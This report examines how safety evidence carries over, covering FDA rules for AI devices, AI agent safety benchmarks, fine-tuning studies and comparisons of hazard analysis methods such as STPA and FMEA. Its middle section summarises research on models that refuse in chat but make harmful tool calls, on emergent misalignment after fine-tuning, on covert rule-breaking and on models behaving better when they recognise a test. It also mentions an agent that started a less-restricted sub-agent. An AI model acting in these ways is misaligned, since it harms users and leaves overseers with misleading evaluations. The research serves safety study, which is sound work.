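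Some recalls of "AI devices" may therefore have nothing to do with the AI. Muehlematter and colleagues thought only a few of the recalls they examined might have affected the AI. Requiring clinical studies still seems worthwhile for devices whose errors could change a patient's treatment, but the recall data alone do not show how many recalls those studies would prevent.

### FDA rules for planned changes to AI devices

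Developers may want to retrain an AI device every few months, and a new 510(k) submission each time would be slow. The FDA therefore accepts a predetermined change control plan, in which the company describes future changes when it first applies. Its current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), followed a version from December 2024. The plan has three parts, as Vecchione, in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, explains:

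- the changes the company intends to make
- the method it will use to develop, test and introduce them
- an assessment of their effects

If the FDA authorises the plan, the company can make the changes it covers without a new application for each one. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) note in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that other changes can still require a new submission.

For example, a company might plan to retrain a fracture detector on images from new scanners and release each version only if it finds at least 90% of fractures in a set test. A fixed minimum prevents the gradual decline that can occur when each version only has to match the last. But the company writes the plan before it knows how retraining will change the detector. If a new version becomes worse at finding fractures in children and the test contains only adults, the update can still pass.

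Few companies used these plans at first. Almarie and colleagues found them in the summaries of 28 of the 168 AI devices authorised in 2024, though most of those devices came before the final guidance.

The FDA is also considering how to review devices based on generative AI, which can produce open-ended text or images. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper, which is not yet policy, and asked for comments by 19 October. One idea is a "competency assessment" modelled on the training of doctors, according to National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The discussion paper also raises the need to monitor a device's underlying general-purpose model, which another company may control.

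The FDA is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before release and rely more on monitoring afterwards, as Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) reports. That would be risky unless the monitoring can detect the harms that matter.

### What recall data miss

A recall happens only if someone notices a problem, connects it to the device and reports it, and the company then acts. Any of these steps can fail. If an AI program misses a tumour and the radiologist misses it too, the hospital may treat the miss as an ordinary human error and not suspect the program, much as staff at Yakima did not suspect the Therac-25.

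Suppose a device harms 20 patients and each case has an independent 5% chance of leading to a report. The chance that the company and the FDA receive no reports is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%.

The existing reports are incomplete. Ren and colleagues searched an FDA adverse event database, along with safety notices from 18 European countries, and found no matching entry for 22 of the 43 recalled AI devices. They matched records by device and manufacturer names, so inconsistent naming may explain some of the missing matches.

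Recall rates usually count device models without accounting for how much each one is used. A fault is much more likely to be found in a scanner used in a thousand hospitals than in one used in a single clinic. Differences in use may partly explain why publicly traded companies made 53% of the AI devices studied by Lee and colleagues but accounted for 92% of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may have pressed these companies to launch too early, but the companies may also sell more units or look harder for faults.

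Recall records omit fixes that companies released as software updates without labeling them recalls, so Lee and colleagues could not count them. Other products are not regulated as devices at all. In January 2026 the FDA widened the range of decision-support software that companies can sell without its review, according to Mondaq's *FDA Loosens The Reins*. If one of these programs gives doctors bad advice, the device recall records may not show it.

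## Experiments on whether AI safety training and tests carry over

AI developers can defend a new model by comparing it with older ones, much as medical device companies do with new products. In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) give the example of a language model whose two earlier versions have worked safely for more than a year. The latest version does at least as well on their safety benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks with a scoring rule, so the developer concludes that it is safe too.

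The paper calls this inductive reasoning, which generalises from observed results, and lists it as one basis for comparative arguments. It warns that such reasoning cannot guarantee future behaviour and depends on how well the tests cover real use. Researchers have examined this coverage by studying whether a model still behaves safely when it receives tools, when a developer trains it further, and when it recognises that it is being tested.

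### What a benchmark comparison leaves out

A traditional safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. In aviation or rail, engineers write a detailed specification, list the hazards and show that the design controls them. The design then usually stays fixed until the next formal change. Lee, Zhu and colleagues explain why this method is hard to apply to AI. Developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training it. Its behaviour also depends on its instructions, its tools and the data it can search, so an assessor cannot judge its safety apart from the product around it. A company that builds a product on another firm's model may not know when that firm updates it.

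This contrast is slightly oversimplified, because the Ariane 5 developers had a specification and a fixed design and still left out the relevant trajectory. But AI developers change their systems much faster.

The baseline can be weak as well. In a review of 112 studies, Lee, Zhu and colleagues found that people who claimed a new system was no worse than an older one often did not say how thoroughly the older one had been assessed, or how large a decline they would accept. Their own pattern for updated models requires "no statistically significant degradation" from the previous version, which can be easy to meet. Suppose a benchmark has 200 harmful requests, and the old model complies with four and the new one with eight. The rate has doubled, and the data are compatible with a rise of about five percentage points, but the difference is not statistically significant. A smaller benchmark would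 make the standard even easier to meet.

A better method is to choose the largest acceptable decline in advance and show with high confidence that the real decline is smaller. The paper recommends this for systems that have no agreed right answers, but its case study shows how the limit can be set too high. Software replaced one of two human reviewers of government tenders, and inconsistency between the reviewers was 2.8%, compared with 3.0% when both were human. The limit was 5%, so a process clearly worse than the human one could have passed.

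Even a large benchmark does not show how often a model will fail in use. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, distinguishes tests that look for faults, which favour difficult cases, from tests that estimate reliability, which need cases in the proportions users will present them. The failure rate in use is:

Σ (share of requests of kind i) × (failure rate on kind i)

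Suppose an old model mishandles 2% of harmful chat requests and 4% of harmful requests that involve tools, while its successor mishandles 1% and 20%. On a benchmark of chat requests, the successor looks twice as safe. If half of the harmful requests in use involve tools, the successor mishandles 10.5% of all harmful requests, compared with 3% for the old model.

### From chat to agents

Developers have mostly trained and tested refusals in conversation. An agent can do harm through a tool, such as one that transfers money, without writing anything objectionable. To measure this, Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues wrote 110 openly malicious tasks for *AgentHarm* (2024), such as ordering a forged passport, each requiring several simulated tools. Many leading models carried out a large number of the tasks, although nobody had tried to bypass their safety training. *A Survey on Agentic Security*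 (2025) reports a harm score of 82.2% for Mistral Large 2. The score gives partial credit, so it is not the share of tasks the model completed.

A model that scores high on such tasks might also have complied in conversation, so the score alone does not show that the tools caused the compliance. Kumar and colleagues compared the two settings in a test called BrowserART. The survey reports that GPT-4o complied with 12% of harmful requests in chat and 74% of direct harmful requests when it controlled a web browser.

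Some refusal behavior carried over from chat to agents. In *SafeArena* (2025), a benchmark of web tasks, Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused about 58% of the harmful tasks, while Qwen-2-VL-72B rarely refused. Without a chat refusal rate for the same tasks, it is hard to tell how much the web setting reduced Claude's refusals.

*Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) made a closer comparison, using matched versions of 384 harmful requests in finance, healthcare, education and law. In the chat version, the model could only reply in words. In another version, it also had tools, such as one that changes a student's grade, and a program checked its tool calls against 20 rules for forbidden actions. The last three columns count only requests that the model had refused in chat.

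| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe tool call, all instructions | With neutral instructions | With safety reminders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 63% | 39% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 29% | 25% | 23% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 23% | 37% | 11% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 13% | 25% | 3% |
| Command R7B | 67% | 10% | 8% | 4% |

A high refusal rate in chat did not reliably predict safety with tools. Qwen and Llama refused about the same share of requests in chat, but Qwen made unsafe tool calls more than twice as often. Safety reminders in the model's standing instructions helped all five models, and almost closed the gap for Gemma.

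Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that differences in wording weaken the comparison, because the tool versions named particular tools and the chat versions did not. Chance may also explain part of the gap. A model that randomly refuses each request three times in four would comply with a quarter of the requests it had just refused if asked them again in the same chat setting. A second chat run would show how large this effect is.

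*Tool Specifications Matter* (2026) avoids the wording problem by leaving the user's request unchanged. The agent version added only a description of the agent's role, instructions for using tools and the tools' specifications. The refusal rate on harmful requests fell from 58% to 3%. This is stronger evidence that the agent setting itself reduces refusals, although a refusal rate does not measure how many of the tasks an agent could have completed.

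Large commercial models can also refuse in words and act anyway. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) tested six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, in over 17,000 runs. Every model sometimes refused a request in its final message after making a forbidden tool call. This happened 219 times even with safety reminders. Five of the seven harmful scenarios in each field included an attempt to get round the model's safety training, so the pooled results do not measure how the models respond to plain requests. In some of these cases, the model may have looked up private data, recognised the problem and then declined to pass the data on, which is better than disclosing it.

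### Agents that stayed safe

Models that behave safely on their own sometimes still do so inside an agent. In *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?*, Lee, Sriram and Erichson (2026) gave 50 harmful chemistry requests to four OpenAI models, first on their own and then inside five science agents. Each agent was a harness, the instructions and software that connect a model to its tools. They tried each request three times and counted it as a failure if any answer was harmful.

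The results for direct requests depended on both the model and the harness. GPT-5.2 failed on 2% of requests on its own, 20% inside the ChemToolAgent harness and 72% inside the DrugAgent harness. DrugAgent also raised the failure rate of GPT-5.5 from 4% to 50% and of GPT-5.6-Luna from 10% to 28%. But GPT-6-Luna, the newest of the four models, failed on 4% of requests on its own and on 2% to 4% inside the five harnesses.

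One harness, STELLA, did not raise the failure rate of any of the four models on direct requests. It also improved GPT-5.2's score on a set of difficult science questions from 62% to 76%, so making a model more capable did not have to make it less safe. DrugAgent lowered the same score to 28% and made harmful answers far more common.

GPT-6-Luna's two failures in 50 are limited evidence of safety. It explicitly refused only 46% of the direct requests when used alone, and about 9% inside DrugAgent. Some of its other answers may have been harmless only because they were incomplete or wrong, in which case a more capable successor might give harmful ones. With such a small sample, the result is also compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 14%. Another AI model judged the answers, and Lee, Sriram and Erichson call for experts to assess them.

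An assessor using conservative Bayesian inference would have to assign a probability to the claim that an agent is no worse than its chatbot version. These results suggest a low probability for an untested combination of model and harness, even when the model has done well on its own.

### Telling a weak model from a weak benchmark

A poor result can mean that a model's safety training does not generalise, or that the benchmark measures behaviour poorly. In Cartagena and Teixeira's tests, Claude avoided forbidden tool calls in 80% of harmful runs with neutral instructions, while the other five models did so in 21% to 33%. Claude made no tool call in 74% of runs. In runs with at least one call, all six models avoided forbidden calls only 11% to 24% of the time.

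This suggests that Claude's advantage came largely from avoiding tools. But excluding runs without tool calls also excludes every case in which a model recognised the danger and stopped before acting, so the narrower range may understate the advantage. A fair comparison also needs harmless tasks that require the same tools, to show whether a model avoids tools generally or only when a request is harmful.

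When DeepSeek V3.2's instructions encouraged tool use, its safe rate unexpectedly rose from 21% to 50%. But the model was making fewer calls of every kind, and among runs with a call, the safe rate rose only from 14% to 22%. The overall score was misleading because the model had become only slightly better at telling permitted calls from forbidden ones.

The scoring rules can also be too broad. In four of the six fields, any call to a tool that could return private data counted as forbidden, whatever the model requested. On legitimate tasks, the rules wrongly flagged 3.8% of runs overall and 14.2% of DeepSeek's. These errors are too small to explain the main results, but they could change the ranking of models with similar scores.

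*Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) argues, more basically, that refusal is the wrong measure for agents. Suppose a manager asks an agent to send the staff records for a project to a colleague who is allowed to see names but not salaries. Refusing would leave the work undone, while sending the full records would break the rules. The safe action is to send only the names, but a score based on whether the agent refused or complied cannot represent that.

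Another recent benchmark, *AgentBoundary* (2026), keeps the tools, the situation and the available actions the same and changes only the facts that determine whether an action is allowed. For example, an agent might handle the same refund twice, once with a manager's approval and once without. An agent that always refuses would fail the first version, and one that always complies would fail the second. This design can separate judgement from a general reluctance to use tools.

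Measurements inside models suggest that part of the problem is a real failure of safety training to generalise. Gupta and colleagues identified a pattern of internal activity that differs between harmful and harmless requests and is related to refusal. In four of the five models, this signal was weaker when tools were present, and in all five a weaker signal made an unsafe tool call more likely. When they restored the signal to its level in chat, unsafe calls fell by 90% in Gemma and by 13% to 34% in the other four models. This was mostly because the models stopped calling tools, and at least 80% of the calls that models still made were unsafe. The weaker signal therefore explains only part of the failure.

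Flawed scoring is also unlikely to explain the largest differences. *Tool Specifications Matter* measured refusals in both settings, and Lee, Sriram and Erichson used the same judges with and without a harness. A biased judge could distort both rates, but its errors would have to differ greatly between the two sets of answers to produce a gap as large as 2% versus 72%. The size of the problem in a particular product is much less certain, because it depends on the tools, the instructions and what users ask.

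### From a base model to a fine-tuned one

Companies often fine-tune a finished model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples for a particular job. A hospital might fine-tune one on its own letters. If the original model passed its safety tests, the company may assume that the fine-tuned version will pass them too.

In 2023 Qi, Zeng and colleagues tested whether safety training survives further fine-tuning in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and a small Llama 2 chat model on Alpaca, a public set of ordinary instructions and answers not intended to make models harmful, and then gave them 330 harmful requests. The share of harmful answers, as graded by GPT-4, rose from about 6% to 32% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16% for Llama 2. Mixing safety examples into the training data reduced the increase but did not eliminate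 it.

A 2024 follow-up by Qi and other colleagues, *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, offers an explanation. Safety training had mainly changed the first few words of a model's answers, such as the opening of a refusal, and later training could easily undo that change. When the researchers limited how far fine-tuning could alter those words, models kept more of their safe behaviour and still learned the new task, so the loss is not inevitable.

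Fine-tuning can also create problems that a refusal benchmark does not measure. In *Emergent Misalignment*, published in 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples whose answers contained security flaws that nobody had asked for or mentioned. They then asked it questions unrelated to code. On eight selected questions, they classed about 20% of its answers as misaligned, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. On a broader set of questions chosen in advance, the share was about 6%.

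In the control experiments, models trained on secure code did not change in this way. Neither did models trained on the same flawed code when the user had requested it for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class. The flawed code alone was therefore not enough to cause the change, which seemed to depend on the examples showing an assistant harming a user who trusted it.

The fine-tuned models still refused most openly harmful requests, so a developer who reran only its old refusal benchmark could have approved a model that gave sinister answers to ordinary questions. This is clear evidence against judging an updated model by its predecessor's benchmarks, although the researchers had deliberately used bad training data.

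The version of the study published in *Nature* in January 2026 reported misaligned answers in up to half of cases for some models. In 2025, Turner, Soligo and colleagues reproduced the effect with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports advice, in models with as few as half a billion weights, far fewer than the largest models have.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, also from 2025, OpenAI researchers looked for a cause. They found patterns of internal activity that seemed to correspond to kinds of character, including a "toxic persona" that became more active after the bad training. Further training on a few hundred good examples largely restored normal behaviour. This suggests that the model had kept its earlier safety training in some form, and that a developer who detects the problem can often repair it with little extra training.

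These experiments do not show how often ordinary fine-tuning causes such broad changes. A company's data might contain a few careless answers among thousands of good ones, which is very different from a set in which every answer is flawed. The earlier result with Alpaca is more relevant to everyday use, but it comes from old models.

### From tests to real use

A model might also behave well in a test because it recognises the test. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues asked models to distinguish transcripts of evaluations from transcripts of real use. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the evaluation as more test-like about 83% of the time. The human comparison group scored 92%, and guessing would give 50%.

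Recognising a test when asked is different from noticing it unprompted and acting on it. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, studied this with OpenAI in September 2025. They trained two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to reason about a written set of rules against deception before acting. After the training, the rate of covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or hiding relevant information, fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

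The tests included situations unlike those in the training, which suggests that the safety training carried over, but some of the improvement came from models recognizing that they were being tested. The models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they were probably in a test. When the researchers added such statements to the reasoning, covert actions became rarer, and when they removed them, covert actions became more common. The experiment could not establish exactly how much of the improvement was due to this recognition.

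A model's recognition of tests can also change during training. It rose from 2% to 20.6% in an experimental training run in the same study. If a model misbehaves in 10% of cases when it does not recognise a test and never when it does, its measured rate of misbehaviour is 9.8% at 2% recognition and about 7.9% at 20.6%. A developer comparing the two versions would see the measured rate fall by about a fifth, even if both would misbehave in 10% of cases in real use.

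Anthropic published another measurement later that month, in its report on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's responses included suspicions of being tested in about 13% of the conversations in an automated check of its behaviour. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed internal activity associated with recognising tests, misbehaviour increased in some cases. This supports the concern that recognising tests had improved the model's scores, although changing a model's internal activity can also affect its behaviour in other ways.

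These percentages depend on which tests the researchers use, so they cannot be used to rank the models. They also count only what a model writes. A model may recognise a test without writing that it has, or mention the possibility and then behave as it would have anyway. A fall in such statements after training could mean that the model recognises fewer tests, or only that it writes about them less.

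More realistic tests should reduce the problem, but a model can also make the opposite mistake and treat a real system as a simulation. Anthropic first thought its models had done this in the hacking incidents of 2026. Developers can check for both errors by varying how realistic a test looks while keeping the task the same. If a new model does better than its predecessor only in the versions that look artificial, its higher score is weak evidence of how it will behave in use.

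## Trials that compare methods of hazard analysis

People discovered most of the hazards described so far only after something had gone wrong. Hazard analysis is an attempt to find such hazards earlier by working through a fixed set of questions about a system. *Hazard analysis methods of digital I&C systems* (Teikari, 2014) reviews four methods for nuclear plant controls. Three are traditional: failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), hazard and operability studies (HAZOP) and fault tree analysis. The fourth, system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), is more recent.

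### Four methods applied to one AI agent

Suppose a company lets an AI agent free up space on a shared drive. The agent reads an index that gives the date someone last opened each file. It picks files that nobody has opened for a year and sends delete commands to the storage system. An employee approves each batch. A backup program copies the drive every night and keeps each copy for 30 days.

An analyst using FMEA lists the parts and asks how each could fail and what would follow. The index might give a wrong date, causing the agent to delete a file that is used every day. The backup program might stop without anyone noticing. The analyst then scores each failure for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, and multiplies the scores to get a risk priority number. But FMEA doesn't lead the analyst to ask about parts that work. If someone notices on day 40 that a file is missing,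 the last copy has already expired, even though the backup program worked as intended.

In HAZOP, a team of usually five or six people applies guide words such as "more", "late" and "other than" to the intended operation. For "more", they might consider a batch of 5,000 files, which no employee will read before approving. For "other than", they might consider a shortcut that takes the agent into another department's folder. The guide words are less helpful when the intended operation is itself dangerous. If the agent is meant to delete files that have gone unopened for a year, deleting the company's emergency plan would not be a deviation, even though the plan may have gone unopened because there was no emergency.

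Fault tree analysis starts from a known bad event, called the top event, and works down to combinations of causes. Bell Laboratories developed it in the early 1960s for the Minuteman missile. Here the top event might be "the company permanently loses a file it needs", which requires a wrong deletion and a missing backup. If these are independent and have yearly chances of 10% and 1%, the yearly chance of losing a file is 0.1%. If the agent's account can also delete backups, one mistake could cause both, and the analyst has to add that as a separate branch. The tree covers only its top event, so it would not include the agent copying salaries into a public report. The analyst can also leave out causes, as AECL did with programming errors in the Therac-25.

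STPA, which Nancy Leveson has developed since 2004, treats safety as a problem of control. The analyst lists the losses to avoid, draws a diagram of who gives commands to whom and what feedback they receive, and asks four questions about each command. For "delete", the answers might be:

- If the command is missing, customer data stays on the drive after the law requires its removal.
- If the agent gives the command, it may delete a file that someone needs.
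- If the command comes at the wrong time, it may remove a file before the nightly backup has copied the latest changes.
- If the command stops too soon, it may delete half of a linked set of files and leave a database unusable.

The analyst then asks why each could happen. The index might record when a person last opened a file but not when a program did. A payroll program could then read a table every month while the index showed the table as unused. The employee, seeing the same index, would approve the deletion. The company would then be unable to pay its staff, even though no part had failed.

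In STPA, the analyst applies the four questions only to control actions shown in the diagram. OpenAI's long-running model, for example, once started a second agent with fewer restrictions than the job required. If the diagram has no line from the model to a second agent, the questions don't cover that action. A skilled analyst could probably find any of these hazards with any of the methods, but each method makes different hazards hard to overlook.

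### An experiment with 21 students

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, compared STPA, FMEA and fault trees at the University of Stuttgart. They randomly divided 21 students into three groups of seven. Each group applied all three methods, one to each of three systems: train doors, a car's anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision-warning system. Each method was used once by every group and once on every system, which limits the advantage that a strong group or an easy system could give it.

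The students had two hours of training in each method and two hours to apply it. Their task was to write safety requirements for the software, for example that the doors must stay closed while the train is moving. The averages were:

| Method | Share of all requirements found | Share of all types of requirement found | Minutes taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 |
| FMEA | 33% | 63% | 94 |
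| Fault tree analysis | 23% | 40% | 88 |

STPA did best in the first column, and the differences between all three methods were statistically significant. STPA also took the longest, but the extra time seems worthwhile, because its share of requirements was 36% higher than FMEA's for 23% more time.

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner call the first measure "recall", which normally means the share of everything there is to find. They measured each method's share of the total that the three methods produced, so a requirement that all the groups missed lowered no group's score. The three shares add up to 100%, which can happen only if the total counted shared requirements more than once or if no two methods produced the same requirement for a system, which seems unlikely. In either case, the figures compare the lengths of the lists and do not show how complete any list was.

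Each average comes from only three sessions, and the students rated their experience of safety analysis as low. A method with detailed prompts may help beginners more than experts, who already know many of the questions. The research group may also have favored STPA, since one of its students was developing software to support it. The participants did not know the hypotheses, which removes one way for such a preference to affect the results.

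### Two analysts and one braking system

A smaller comparison had a more even result. *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017) applied both methods to a system that warns a driver of a likely collision and brakes if the driver does not respond. One author had already analysed the system with STPA. Another then applied FMEA using the same documents, without seeing the STPA results.

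STPA produced 22 hazards and FMEA 21. Thirteen of the FMEA hazards matched eleven of the STPA ones, because two of the STPA hazards were broad enough to cover two FMEA hazards each. That left eleven hazards that only STPA had found and eight that only FMEA had found. (The paper's text gives nine for STPA, apparently by subtracting 13 from 22, but its list of matches shows eleven.)

The hazards found only with STPA included a false collision signal that makes the car brake for no reason. Only the FMEA included a failure to switch from automatic to manual braking, which tied for the highest risk score in the analysis, 80 out of a possible 125.

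Another hazard that appeared only on the FMEA list was an attacker imitating one of the car's sensors. The analyst gave it the maximum severity of 5 but the minimum likelihood of 1, and its total score was only 15. Sulaman and colleagues acknowledge that such scores can mislead. These scores are especially doubtful for a hazard new to a type of system, because the analyst has no failure record to estimate its likelihood from.

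The two methods found similar kinds of hazard. Both found many software faults, although some supporters of STPA had claimed that traditional methods could not. STPA gave more detailed causes, such as a missing, wrong or late signal. The authors classed none of the hazards on either list as human error. They suggest that the system involves little human input, but it warns the driver and resets itself when the driver brakes. A driver who braked too gently might therefore cancel the automatic braking the car needed.

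Only one analyst used each method, so the effect of the method can't be separated from the effect of the analyst. The FMEA analyst had 20 years of experience in industry, and the STPA analyst had about five years in research. The totals might have been quite different if they had swapped methods.

Even so, the eight hazards found only with FMEA count against the claim in the *STPA Primer*, an introduction to the method, that STPA identifies a "superset" of the causes that other techniques identify. The analyst might have found all eight with STPA by applying it correctly, but the same could be said of FMEA and the eleven hazards missed with it. Someone choosing a method needs to know what ordinary analysts find with it.

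Sulaman and colleagues also point out that earlier comparisons of STPA with bottom-up methods such as FMEA came from people who had introduced STPA or helped to develop it. In one, Fleming and colleagues analysed a procedure that lets aircraft change altitude over oceans, and identified 19 safety requirements missing from two official documents. This is useful evidence that the official analysis had gaps. But developers know their own method unusually well, and someone who reads an earlier analysis before looking for what it missed has an advantage over the people who wrote it.

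The Stuttgart experiment and the braking study compared structured methods only with one another. Neither included a group that worked from an older system's hazard list, so they cannot show how much better any structured method is than an inherited procedure at finding hazards specific to a type of system.

### Tests on nuclear plant controls

Nuclear plants have been replacing older control equipment with digital systems. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) does research for electricity companies. In September 2013, EPRI project manager Ray Torok told advisers to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission that EPRI's members found traditional methods of hazard analysis less effective than they wanted for digital controls. EPRI had compared FMEA, fault trees, HAZOP, STPA and a method called purpose graph analysis, according to slides from Idaho National Laboratory.

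Torok's main point in the transcript of the NRC's *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems* (2013) was that analysts can look at the wrong level of a system. An engineer may know every way a valve can fail and still not be able to predict how its failure would affect the plant without knowing what the valve does there. FMEA starts with such parts and can fill a thousand pages, many about failures that do not affect safety. Torok guessed that starting from the accidents to avoid might reduce this to a hundred pages.

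EPRI concluded that no single method was sufficient and that analysts had to combine several, according to the NRC's record of a later presentation. The combination included FMEA of both functions and components, as well as event trees, which trace what could follow from an initial event. EPRI and Sandia National Laboratories then combined STPA and fault trees in a procedure called HAZCADS. The two methods can offset each other's weaknesses, since STPA can suggest causes that do not involve a failure, and a fault tree can show how those causes combine with broken parts.

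STPA also did well in a blind test, in which analysts look for a problem without being told what it is. Thomas (2018), in *Digital I&C Lessons learned across industries*, describes the test, which used the controls of a steam-driven pump that supplies water to a reactor in an emergency. The real system had had a problem although no component had failed. Using STPA, the analysts identified that a command to open a valve further would be dangerous if the turbine was already turning too fast. One possible cause they listed was an "enable" signal that reached the controller after steam had begun to flow.

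This is a better test than asking whether a method could have found the cause of a famous accident, because analysts who already know the cause can easily steer towards it. But it is one success, and the list contained fourteen possible causes for that command alone. A longer list is more likely to include the right cause, but it helps only if engineers have time to check the others. Thomas also co-wrote the STPA handbook, so he is not a neutral judge. He attended the 2013 meeting as part of EPRI's delegation.

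NRC staff later tried STPA on a digital reactor protection system, using documents from a withdrawn reactor design. According to the NRC, one team worked with a facilitator in weekly meetings over five months, while a second learned the basics at its own pace and observed. The exercise could show whether regulators can learn the method, but not whether FMEA would have found the same problems in five months, because the second team did not carry out another analysis for comparison.

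### Structured analysis of AI systems

In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) writes that AI companies have mostly looked for hazards through workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts. In the companies' published safety frameworks, he found no systematic method for identifying hazards. He applied STPA to a scenario from another paper, in which an agent that an AI company uses for research might leak confidential code.

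The analysis began with six possible losses and 18 hazards, then focused on one of each. Mylius diagrammed the links between the agent, the people supervising it and the software around it, and asked STPA's four questions about each command. He identified many possible unsafe actions and examined four in detail. In one, the company shuts the agent down too late after an attempted leak. In another, a human reviewer mistakenly approves harmful work.

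STPA identified additional causes that involve several parts of the company. Testing the agent alone would not reveal that its supervisors respond slowly, or that warnings fail to reach them, as happened at OpenAI before the Hugging Face breach.

Mylius concludes that STPA can find causes that unstructured analysis "may" miss, and the cautious wording is appropriate. The demonstration applied only STPA, to one imagined deployment, so it did not measure how many of these causes a good workshop would have found. It took its hazards from an existing threat model, so it did not test whether STPA can find a hazard that the threat model left out. Mylius chose the four unsafe actions as illustrations and did not claim they were the most important.

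Google's trial of STPA on the reliability of its services offers some evidence of practical benefit. Mylius reports that two engineers working part-time for five months found defects whose early correction would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. This is more useful to a company than knowing how many hazards a method lists. But it is a judgement about what would have happened, and someone in the original project would still have had to act on the finding.

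A common objection to structured analysis is that it takes too much work. In *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025) propose letting a language model do much of this work while people make the important decisions. Their position paper illustrates the approach with one example, a chatbot that recommends hiking trails.

Hong and colleagues used GPT-4o to help identify 20 groups of people with an interest in the chatbot and 145 losses those groups might suffer. The model then listed 1,159 possible hazards in a few minutes for less than two dollars. They used it to merge similar hazards, with a person supervising, and ended with 50. They write that they would not have anticipated many of the hazards without the systematic process.

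These numbers show how easily a model can produce a list, but not how many real hazards the list contains or misses. Merging can also hide important differences. One of the 50 covers recommending trails "in ecologically sensitive areas or during hazardous conditions". These need different safeguards, because the first might damage plants and the second might kill a hiker. The paper then designs safeguards for three other hazards, including poor personalisation. These were only illustrations, but they show that someone must still decide which hazards on a long list matter most.

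If a company uses the same language model to write a list of hazards and to review it, the review may well miss hazards that the list missed, since even different models often make the same mistakes. A fair test would give several teams the same unfamiliar system, let only some of them use a model, and have independent experts judge the results.

### Why no list of hazards is certainly complete

Analysts can show that they have answered every question in a method. In STPA, 24 commands with four questions about each make a table of 96 boxes, and a reviewer can see whether any are empty. But a full table proves only that the analysts have covered every command in their diagram of the system. To prove that the diagram includes everything relevant, they would need a full list of what can cause harm, which is what they are trying to produce.

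Even with a perfect diagram, there may be too many combinations of failures to examine. If a system has 100 parts and each can fail in three ways, there are 300 single failures, 44,550 pairs and about 4.4 million sets of three. FMEA normally considers one failure at a time, and a fault tree includes only the combinations that lead to its top event.

Two independent lists can give a rough idea of how much is missing, by a method biologists use to count fish. In the braking study, FMEA found 11 of the 22 hazards on the STPA list, or half. If it also found half of all the hazards, then its own total, which is 19 after merging the ones that STPA treated as single hazards, implies:

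19 / 0.5 = 38 hazards

The two analysts found 30 hazards between them, so about eight would remain unfound. The calculation assumes that every hazard is equally easy to find and that the two methods miss hazards independently. But a hazard that is hard for one analyst to find is often hard for the other, so the true number is probably higher. Like the Good-Turing estimate, the calculation also leaves out any kind of hazard that neither method could have found.

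Defenders of structured analysis can accept all this. Mylius argues that a developer needs a systematic method to be highly confident that it has missed no significant risk, though having one is not sufficient. A written structure also lets an outsider challenge the analysis by pointing to a missing line in the diagram or a hazard rated too mild. After a workshop without one, it can be hard to tell whether the participants considered a hazard and dismissed it or never thought of it.

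A full table can make people overconfident. A reviewer who sees 96 completed boxes may stop looking for hazards, even if the most dangerous command was never on the diagram. It would help to have someone who did not draw the diagram check it for missing parts, but a company may prefer to use that time to fill in the boxes.

More practically, a safeguard can work against causes nobody has listed, as the Therac-20's interlocks did. Torok made the same point about software in nuclear plants. The company with the file-deleting agent could keep every deleted file for a year in storage that the agent cannot reach. This would protect the company against mistaken deletions caused by a wrong date, a misleading index and many other things it had never considered. It would not help if the agent published a confidential file, so the company still has to think of that loss to guard against it.

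## Reviewing changes and watching systems in service

Engineers do most hazard analysis before a system enters service, but they can also look for gaps when someone changes an approved system and while it is in use. US aviation has two rules for checking whether old requirements still fit an aircraft, one for new kinds of design feature and one for new versions of approved aircraft. Official reports on the Boeing 787 and the 737 MAX show how each rule can fail.

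### Special conditions and the Boeing 787's battery

US airliners must meet a standard set of regulations. If an aircraft has a novel or unusual feature that the regulations do not adequately cover, the FAA writes extra requirements, called special conditions, to provide an equivalent level of safety.

In September 2004 Boeing told the FAA that it planned to use two identical lithium-ion batteries in the 787, one as the main battery and one to start the auxiliary power unit, a small engine that supplies electricity. According to the NTSB's *Auxiliary Power Unit Battery Fire* (2014), the FAA decided that its battery regulations did not sufficiently cover the ways lithium-ion batteries can fail. The FAA noted that these batteries were much more prone than older types to thermal runaway, in which a cell gets so hot that its own reactions keep heating it.

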